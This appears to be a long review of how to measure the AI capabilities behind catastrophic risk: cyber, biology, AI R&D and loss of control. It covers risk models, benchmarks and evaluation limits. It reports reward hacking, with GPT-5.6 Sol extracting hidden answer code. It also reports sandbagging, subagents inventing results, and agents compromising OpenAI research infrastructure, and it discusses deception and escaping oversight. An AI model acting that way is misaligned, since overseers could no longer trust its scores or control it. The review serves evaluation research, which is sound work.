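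They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are weak. They chose the exposure factors themselves, divided the $500 billion among the kinds of attack so that the parts would add up, and ran no Monte Carlo simulation. But the comparison with $1 billion doesn't require precise figures, since starting from $100 billion instead of $500 billion would still give about $13.6 billion a year.

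A larger uncertainty is that the model doesn't include defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, invoice fraud and common malware, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI cancelled all of the harm from these sources, $18.25 billion would remain.

Anterola and colleagues don't use the dollar figures in their proposed threshold, though. Its lowest level applies when a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, at a rate distinguishable from zero with a budget of 100 million tokens. They prefer this to a rule such as "above 5%" because any particular percentage would be hard to defend and no model had completed the attack before 2026.

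Anterola and colleagues would count a success rate as distinguishable from zero when the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. With the interval they chose, known as Clopper–Pearson, one success is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which they require testers to fix in advance. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of failing every time in ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance of failing every time in 100.

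A shared rule would have mattered in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

The higher levels are for models that can discover vulnerabilities or break into hardened targets by themselves. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues judged that AI had reached the level for discovering vulnerabilities in open-source software, but not the level for breaking into hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra has since solved AISI's hardened network, although nobody was defending it.

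### Biology and AI R&D

Murray and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's conditional estimates for biological weapons. Righetti starts from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. He then estimates how much more likely a disaster would become, such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. This separates the question of whether AI has a given effect on novices from the question of how dangerous that effect would be, which people often confuse.

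In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a laboratory trial with 153 participants that addresses the first question for models from mid-2025. Among participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it (four people and five people, if the groups were about equal in size). A rough calculation from these numbers puts the effect of AI between −10 and +7 percentage points, so those models seem unlikely to raise the completion rate on those tasks by ten points.

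AI may still have helped with individual tasks. In the trial, success on each task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the interval ran from about 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. The study of written protocols found a large benefit from AI. The two studies differ in more than the type of task, but a large gain on written protocols doesn't guarantee a similar gain in lab work.

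The uncertainty in that interval compounds in a model that multiplies steps. If an attack needs five such tasks and AI has the same effect on each, a multiple of 1.4 per task makes the whole attack 5.4 times as likely. A multiple of 0.74 makes it about a fifth as likely, and 2.62 makes it 123 times as likely (which is possible only if each task succeeded less than 38% of the time without AI). The highest of these estimates is more than 500 times the lowest, even though the interval comes from one of the largest trials of its kind.

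Anterola and colleagues tried to build a full model for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Most existing tests cover planning and part of one later stage, while the stages with the most serious potential consequences have no agreed tests for AI's contribution. Anterola and colleagues also assign no values to the number of attempts per year or the harm from each success.

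These estimates measure biological harm in deaths rather than dollars. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But adding the harm from cyberattacks and pandemics into one total would still require a rate for converting lives into money.

For AI R&D, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its past trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend, instead of estimating harm. Faster progress could worsen many dangers, including loss of control and concentration of power, without a definite path to any one of them. Such a rule can show when to take more care, but it doesn't estimate how much risk a faster pace adds.

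### Objections and replies

There is very little data on harm caused by AI, so nobody yet knows whether these models predict well. Murray and colleagues reply that numbers at least make errors visible. If a model predicts ten times the damage and crime statistics hardly change, something in the model is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. They hope to register predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers. One of their ransomware models already predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can do all of BountyBench, and they think security firms could detect the rise. Even then, the rise would be hard to attribute, because AI keeps improving while the crime figures are coming in.

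Relying on experts is a second weakness, especially because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. The nuclear industry also uses expert estimates where data are scarce, and the structured discussion is supposed to reduce individual bias. Murray and colleagues accept that different groups of experts could agree and still share a mistake.

The steps don't have to be independent for their probabilities to be multiplied, because experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. But the models leave out other connections. For example, more criminals will probably attempt attacks if attacks become more likely to succeed, but the models don't link those two factors.

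If testers didn't bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately did badly, the many factors estimated from that test would also all be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they included it.

Expert estimates can also miss harm from rare disasters. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $100,000 and the other costs $50 million. The mean is $599,000, about six times the typical cost, and experts who think mainly of typical attacks will miss most of it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. They do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption, which build up through many indirect effects. A capability set based on these models would therefore leave those harms out.

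### What the models imply for the shape of the curve

Anterola and colleagues state that their formula for a chain of steps is not linear in capability. In the invented ransomware scenario, suppose all four factors rise linearly as capability goes from 0 to 1. At the halfway point, 110 groups make 2.5 attempts each, with a 6.5% chance of success and $1.1 million of damage per success, for a total expected damage of $19.7 million. Expected damage rises by $9.7 million over the first half of the capability range and by $14.9 million over the second.

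Over that range, a straight line is an acceptable approximation. But if the same trends continue until capability reaches 2, the damage is $86.2 million, while extending the line through the values at 0 and 1 gives only $59.1 million. Risk would be exactly linear if AI changed only one factor, at a steady rate. That might be roughly true of an AI tool that only lets criminals send more fraudulent messages.

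The cyber study can't show whether real risk grows linearly with capability, because it only ranks tasks by difficulty. The experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it informs, or that the five tasks they picked from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. In the second case, the steeper curve would reflect the choice of tasks rather than risk. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each challenge, which could serve as a unit of difficulty, but some challenges take a long time because they are tedious rather than difficult.

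### What they imply for the choice of set

The cyber study already uses a narrow capability set in a sense, since two benchmarks inform every estimate of AI's effect. Its risk estimates therefore can't be used to test whether that set is sufficient.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money), and SaferAI found no suitable benchmark that did. Yet current AI raised the risk most in the phishing scenario, and Anterola and colleagues attribute most of the added harm to phishing and similar common crimes. Both results depend heavily on assumptions, but together they are a good reason to include persuasion by message in any capability set meant to cover cybercrime.

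Some capabilities can be left out of the estimate. SaferAI doesn't ask experts to estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Perfecting such a step could raise the whole attack's chance of success by at most 18%. Like the bottleneck method, this concentrates testing on the steps where attackers usually fail.

A good indicator can also quickly stop being useful. SaferAI chose Cybench partly because the best models were still far from a perfect score. By July 2026, the best models were solving about 93% of it, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as saturated, although the skills it tests still matter for risk.

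## Which sets have been proposed, and how much risk does each capture?

Four capability sets are plausible candidates for the narrow set. Vaintrob suggested two: everything needed for AI R&D, and long-horizon planning with technical skill. The entries that the frameworks share suggest a third, the misuse set, which consists of cyber offence and chemical and biological capability. The fourth is a broader control set, which adds the abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control, such as situational awareness and deception. Each set covers only some threat models, and progress is much easier to observe on some sets than on others.

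### Everything needed for AI R&D

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The set therefore has a narrow purpose but requires a wide range of skills.

The case for measuring AI's ability to do AI research is that AI with more of this ability can build better AI, which will then be better at hacking, biology and most other things. This one capability would stand for many, as in Karnofsky's list of tripwires. Redwood Research also guesses that there is a large risk at the point where AI can just about automate AI research.

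Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this almost the default story of AI progress. He notes that companies' safety frameworks used to track loss of control through a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, but gradually shifted during 2024 and 2025 to focus mainly on AI R&D.

Reed thinks the story is wrong, because getting good at most things takes practice and AI companies lack the data for their models to practise on. Coding is an exception, since the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job. Training on that is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and learning more efficiently won't help a model that has nothing relevant to learn from.

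He thinks simulated practice wouldn't solve this either, because researchers shut in a data centre couldn't check the simulation against reality. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until a product reaches them. An isolated AI would therefore get better at its own benchmarks and at little else. This is why the title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

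Reed admits that his claims are bombastic and partly guesswork, and he has no direct measurements of how far skills transfer. His argument also applies to some dangerous capabilities more than others. Hacking is much like coding, since it happens in text and a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked. Hands-on laboratory work leaves much less of a record. If Reed is right, AI R&D would still be a fair proxy for cyber offence, but a poor one for biology.

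Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the same disagreement into a formula. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. Let E be the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If E is above 1, algorithmic progress speeds up by itself. Broad capabilities speed up only if

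E + s > 1,

where s is the percentage change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to better algorithms, again for each 1% of efficiency.

Suppose E is 1.2 but s is −0.3, because other skills run short of data. The sum is 0.9, so AI research accelerates while growth in broad capabilities slows. Anyone tracking only AI R&D would then overestimate how fast the other skills were growing. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way of learning quickly on the job, which would make progress broad. Reed replies that researchers would need varied real problems to tell which learning method was best.

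Even if AI R&D capability eventually leads to all the others, it indicates later risk rather than present risk. A model that can't do research may already help a chemist who lacks one piece of knowledge, or write convincing fraudulent emails.

### Whether progress already feeds on itself

Linearity also depends on how much each improvement helps further research. When this feedback is weak, its effect fades, but once it is strong enough, improvements compound and a straight line would soon underestimate the risk.

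Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated where that point lies. They take research effort and algorithmic efficiency to be tripling every year, so they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to effort. Raising efficiency by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort by a factor of 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

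The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If the older model gave no benefit, a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and productivity at individual tasks also overstates the effect on research, which needs computing power as well as labour. But an average can hide a recent change. Gains of 3% per point over the first eight points and 15% over the last eight would also multiply to nearly four. They believe the effect per point is rising, so their estimate doesn't rule out that the newest models are close to the threshold.

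### What anyone can observe about AI R&D

METR's RE-Bench, which Vaintrob's note lists as related work, is an early public test of these skills. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning research-engineering problems on which a program scores agents and human experts working under time limits. Tests like this measure whether an agent can improve results on a metric someone else chose.

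Public benchmarks also saturate quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

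Such evidence now exists, but the companies produce it themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to rate the work, so a shift in how those models assign ratings could distort the trend. The figure is also hard to convert into a research speed-up. If the 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be lower, because the work that Claude leads still takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with the rest.

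In the same month, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour there.

Other figures from OpenAI are more modest. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these figures might suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will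 become bottlenecks.

Kirgis and colleagues offer an outside check. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed. Each question went to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if for a leading conference.

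The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, all without human help apart from a fix to the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, dropped them after small, weak experiments, and settled on less interesting ones.

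The agents also failed to act on criticism. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed many of the same faults.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they have published most of the material so that others can judge it. They didn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest available model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its research abilities, and stronger models have appeared since. The result is good evidence about Opus 4.8 but weak evidence about systems at the end of 2026.

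### Would machine-learning engineering be enough?

Vaintrob wondered about a narrower set, machine-learning engineering alone, which is mostly the building and running phases of the taxonomy. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could already do the engineering but failed at the research, so a high engineering score doesn't show that a model can do the whole job.

The same gap appears inside companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, people's capacity to review it became the constraint. Cunningham and colleagues show how a similar bottleneck can limit progress in training. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one of them to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55. Cutting it to nothing saves only another 5, so efficiency can at most double until someone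 improves the other process. They call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

Testing engineering skill can still rule out danger, because a model that lacks it can't automate AI R&D, but this will soon stop working for the best models. Their research judgement remains uncertain because the evidence conflicts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The agents in Kirgis's experiments did much worse, possibly because steering a whole project for six days is harder than choosing well at one point in it.

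### Long-horizon planning with technical skill

Many threats involve many steps or take a long time to carry out. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps, making a weapon takes many stages, and an AI system trying to stay out of its developer's control would have to sustain its plans for a long time. A model with technical skill but no planning ability needs someone to direct it at every stage. A model with both could replace the team that used to be necessary, so this pair of abilities looks like a bottleneck shared by these threats.

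But planning is a bottleneck only where people can't plan for themselves. A fraudster who wants a persuasive email needs only a few minutes of the model's work. Anterola and colleagues estimate that most of the added harm from cybercrime comes from phishing and similar crimes, which people can often organise themselves. A chemist who lacks one piece of knowledge doesn't need a planner, and a state weapons programme already employs planners. This set therefore captures the risk from unskilled attackers and autonomous AI best, and the risk from the most capable human attackers worst.

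"Planning" also covers several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could keep working for days, but they seldom changed course. One had set aside 42 hours to explore its question but stopped after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards, although they finished with more than half of their usage budgets unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

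In an earlier experiment by much the same group, an agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Persistence may be enough when the goal is clear, as it was there. Many cyberattacks also have clear goals, since an intruder can see whether the data have arrived. Progress is harder to judge in original research, because the researcher has to decide whether a disappointing result is due to a bad idea or a bad experiment. A model could therefore be able to carry out long attacks well before it can carry out long research projects, and an average over both would hide this.

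Progress on planning is fairly easy to observe when a program can check the result. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. However, a longer horizon on checkable tasks may reflect persistence more than the ability to change course.

### Cyber offence with chemical and biological capability

The misuse set measures dangerous skills directly, including those that a person could use within minutes, so it doesn't depend on one skill bringing others with it. It misses acceleration in AI research and most of what would let a system escape control. It covers fraud only if "cyber offence" includes tricking people, which Cybench and BountyBench don't test. The set is wider than its short name suggests, since each heading contains many separate skills.

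Outsiders can follow progress in cyber capabilities through public benchmarks and AISI's simulated networks. Progress in biology is harder to follow. Many older biology tests measure only knowledge, but *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents software tools and tests them on three types of computer-based task: designing DNA fragments, evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, and programming a laboratory robot. A program scores the results.

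For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who could program and had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. The biologists worked without AI for up to five hours per task, and their average scores on the three tasks were 33%, 22% and 20%. Liu and colleagues report that every AI model they tested beat the median expert on all three. The models did worst on evading the checks, the only task with no published method.

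The comparison is less alarming than it sounds. Only nine to 13 experts attempted each task, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology, so the models' lead partly reflects skill at writing code. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the models help novices. Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a real laboratory, where an older OpenAI model's code assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts, with a person setting up the equipment and passing error messages back to the model. This is good evidence that the skill works outside a simulation, though only for one routine procedure.

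Liu and colleagues argue that each task in such a benchmark should match a step on a path to harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete the path. They acknowledge that their three tasks don't cover every step. A model could do well on ABC-Bench and still be little help to someone who lacks laboratory skills, which may be the bottleneck.

Refusals are a growing obstacle to measurement. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every attempt at the task on evading checks, so their results don't measure their ability to do it. Models with openly available weights mostly complied. As safeguards improve, it will become harder for outsiders to measure the strongest closed models on the skills that matter most, unless developers give them special access.

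### Adding the abilities tied to loss of control

A system that couldn't tell when people were watching it, or couldn't mislead them, would probably fail early if it tried to escape control. This is the reason for adding situational awareness and deception to the misuse set. Denkenberger made a similar point in reply to Vaintrob.

Situational awareness and deception also affect how much testers can trust scores on every other capability, since a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible.

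They found no significant cheating. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. This is reassuring evidence of how those agents tended to behave, but it doesn't measure how well they could have deceived someone. Estimating expected harm from this set would require evidence about both.

Events in 2026 suggest that AI R&D can't stand in for this set. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Seven weeks later, it claimed only to have an AI research intern that worked under human direction. The incident depended on skill at breaking into computer systems, so anyone waiting for full automation of AI research as the warning sign would have missed it.

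Progress on the added abilities is the hardest to observe. A low score on a deception test could mean the model can't deceive, or that it deceived the tester. Developers can see more of a model's reasoning and internal workings than outsiders can, so an outside estimate would depend heavily on what developers disclose.

### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements, and no source has measured them. "Well" means good tests of the set would probably show a threat growing. "Partly" means the tests would measure some of the skills the threat requires. "Poorly" means the threat could grow while scores on the set hardly changed.

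| Threat model | AI R&D | Planning and technical skill | Misuse set | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Partly |
| Autonomous attack on a company network | Partly | Well | Well | Well |
| Novice making a biological weapon | Poorly | Partly | Well | Well |
| Expert who lacks one piece of dangerous knowledge | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Well |
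| AI progress that outruns safeguards | Well | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| AI that escapes or sabotages oversight | Partly | Partly | Partly | Well |
| Political manipulation on a large scale | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Partly |
| **Can outsiders observe progress?** | Engineering yes, judgement hardly | Yes, where a program can check results | Cyber yes, biology in part | Hardly, for the added abilities |

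A list that includes AI R&D can safely drop planning with technical skill only if it also includes cyber offence. Planning with technical skill overlaps with AI R&D because a system needs both planning and technical skill to do all six phases of research, and much of what went wrong in Kirgis's experiments was poor planning. But a model might plan well enough for an attack long before it can do research, which cyber tests with long chains of steps would catch.

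The control set contains the misuse set, so the misuse set needs no separate entry. AI R&D and cyber offence should stay separate because, although both rely on programming, capabilities in the two have already diverged. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity while describing its automated researcher as an intern. Chemistry and biology should also stay separate, since the rankings of the 12 models in *FUSE* differed noticeably between the two.

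That leaves AI R&D, cyber offence, chemical capability, biological capability, situational awareness and deception. Persuasion is the clearest omission. Tests of whether a model can mislead its overseers would measure some of this skill, but not how well the model can win over a voter or talk an employee into paying a false invoice.

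## How can ability and coverage be measured as the frontier moves?

That list only names the capabilities. To place a model on Vaintrob's axes, a tester has to score the model on each one and keep the scores comparable as both the models and the tests change.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simple way to score one capability. The tester sorts tasks into levels of difficulty, with several tasks at each level, and runs every task more than once because AI systems perform inconsistently. As difficulty increases, the success rate usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a threshold that the tester chose in advance, such as 10%. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses detail, but many decisions need one.

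The results below are invented. The last two columns give the hardest level at which the model still reaches the chosen rate.

| Skill | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Result with a 10% rule | Result with a 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 98% | 90% | 64% | 30% | 12% | 5 | 3 |
| Building attacks | 95% | 70% | 35% | 11% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| Laboratory planning | 92% | 55% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 3 | 2 |
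| Evading detection | 80% | 25% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 1 |

Averaging the levels and dividing by five gives an average ability of 0.7 with the 10% rule and 0.4 with the 50% rule. If the bar for coverage is level 3, coverage is 75% with the 10% rule and 25% with the 50% rule. The 10% rule suits attackers who can easily try again, and the 50% rule suits those who can't.

Coverage calculated from real figures is just as sensitive to the bar. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding agents complete 79% of tasks without help when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. The plain average of the five rates is 48%.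 Coverage is zero with a bar of 80%, 40% at 70%, 60% at 30%, and 100% at 25%. Publishing coverage at several bars would let readers see how much it depends on the bar.

A success rate also may not show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Trying again helps only with the last group.

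Irregular then compares capability levels with threat models. An attacker can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of skills, each with its own minimum levels, and a model poses the threat once it reaches the minimum levels for any one combination. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to the threat of a fully autonomous attack on a large corporate network. If it also gains basic skills in exploiting flaws and moving between machines, the risk rises sharply, although coverage has grown by only two skills.

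### What a finite test can establish

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) defines a capability as a summary of how a model performs over a whole family of tasks, such as every possible addition problem. A benchmark can cover only a sample of those tasks, and the paper shows when a sample is enough to certify the capability.

Random sampling can measure a model's average success rate regardless of how the model works internally. About 385 randomly chosen tasks are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Testers need more tasks if they want a separate average for each of several settings, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Wu and colleagues prove that if the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to the number of settings, so ten settings would need at least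 3,850 tasks.

When settings overlap, one set of tests can serve them all. Suppose 80% of the tasks at banks are easy and 20% are hard, while power companies have the reverse. A tester runs equal numbers of both and finds that the model solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. Reweighting these results to match each setting gives a success rate of 78% for banks and 42% for power companies. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the number of tests needed grows with 1 + V, where V measures how far the settings are from the best shared mix. V is 0.36 here, so covering both settings takes only modestly more tests. But if power companies also have a type of task that the mix leaves out, reweighting can't show how well the model does on it.

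Claims that allow no exceptions are much harder to support. Suppose a test has 1,048,576 possible questions, and one model answers them all correctly while another fails only on a single block of 1,001 neighbouring questions. A tester who asks 261 questions without knowing where the block is has at most about a one-in-four chance of hitting it, so both models will usually get a perfect score. If the questions were chosen at random, the tester can conclude from a perfect score, with 95% confidence, that the overall failure rate is below about 1.2%, but not that it is zero.

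Wu and colleagues prove their result for Boolean circuits, a standard mathematical model of simple programs, and expect something similar for neural networks. They note an exception for some rules, where any faulty version answers half of all questions wrong, so a few random questions expose it. Knowing how a model works could therefore support stronger claims, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about today's leading models.

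It is easier to establish a model's average ability than to establish that it can't help anyone make a pathogen, because a single prompt that works is enough to refute the second claim.

### What distorts a score

Vaintrob lists several ways benchmarks mislead, which can make even averages wrong. Many tests leave out critical steps, so a model can do well at "planning" on problems far simpler than real ones. Developers may train a model for a particular test, or the answers may leak into its training data. All-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress, then makes it look like a sudden jump. People also design benchmarks to defeat the current best models, which can make the next models look more improved than they are.

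Some of these faults have remedies. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked researchers for tests built around the bottlenecks in a threat model. To score highly, an AI model would have to work out the necessary subtasks and link them together on its own. Open Philanthropy preferred partial credit to pass-or-fail grading. It also wanted private questions alongside public ones, because a gap between the two scores reveals leaked questions. If a model solves 80% of the public questions and 65% of equally hard private ones, 65% is the better measure of its ability.

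SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, had two faults that pushed scores in opposite directions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the 500, so a model that wrote only correct code might score as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that had memorized the published solutions could score higher. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

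Cheating can distort a measurement even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

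| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The lowest and highest values are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Leaving the cheating out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. That is a sensible basis for a safety decision, but because the judgment relies on the trend, it can't also be used as evidence for the trend.

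Testers who count cheating only as a failure lose information that is useful for estimating risk. A model that finds and exploits a bug in its test environment hasn't done the assigned task, but it has shown a skill that matters for cyber offence. Testers could record such cases separately.

The software around a model also affects its score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with neutral software and 99.9% with a specialised adapter. The score with neutral software is better for comparing developers, but the score with the adapter is closer to the model's full capability.

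Safeguards, by contrast, can lower scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a test covering 11 fields, on which the best model scores 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the test's makers think safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the cyber, biology and alignment fields, Astra moves from third place to first. Every model scored zero in law, a field for which the article doesn't mention filters. An average over all 11 fields therefore mixes what models can't do with what their developers prevent them from doing.

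Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

### Why scores are lower bounds

A model may fail a task it is able to do because its prompts or tools were poor, so failure is weaker evidence about ability than success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cyber-security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of cases of a common type of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

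Average ability and coverage are therefore lower bounds too, apart from errors caused by leaks and faulty scoring. If testers' tools improve, scores will rise even when the models stay the same. Testers can separate the effect of better tools from that of better models by running an old model with the new tools. Suppose an old model scored 20% with old tools and scores 35% with new ones, while a new model scores 60% with the new tools. Of the 40-point rise, 25 points come from the model and 15 from the tools.

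Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can't establish upper bounds on a model's ability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have brought out all of it. For misuse, they accept the weaker standard that testers get more out of the model than attackers could. Testers have an advantage if they can use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, but they lose most of it once attackers can get the weights. An AI system acting on its own is even harder to assess, since it might use abilities no tester discovered.

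Open Philanthropy set a more modest goal of reliable upper bounds "within available budgets". Such bounds are probably enough for estimating next year's harm from ordinary criminals, whose budgets are also limited, but they are a poor basis for ruling out a catastrophe caused by a state or by the AI system itself.

### Following the frontier

Progress looks fast on every published measure, but the rate depends on the period and the tests. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, and Newsroom America puts it at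 four months.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon since 2019, original paper | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR's horizon since 2023, older tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR's horizon since 2023, newer tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR's horizon, as Newsroom America gives it | 4 months | 8 times |
| METR's horizon since 2024, newer tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
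| AISI's cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Over two years, doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 64, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 295. Newer models soon exceeded AISI's estimate.

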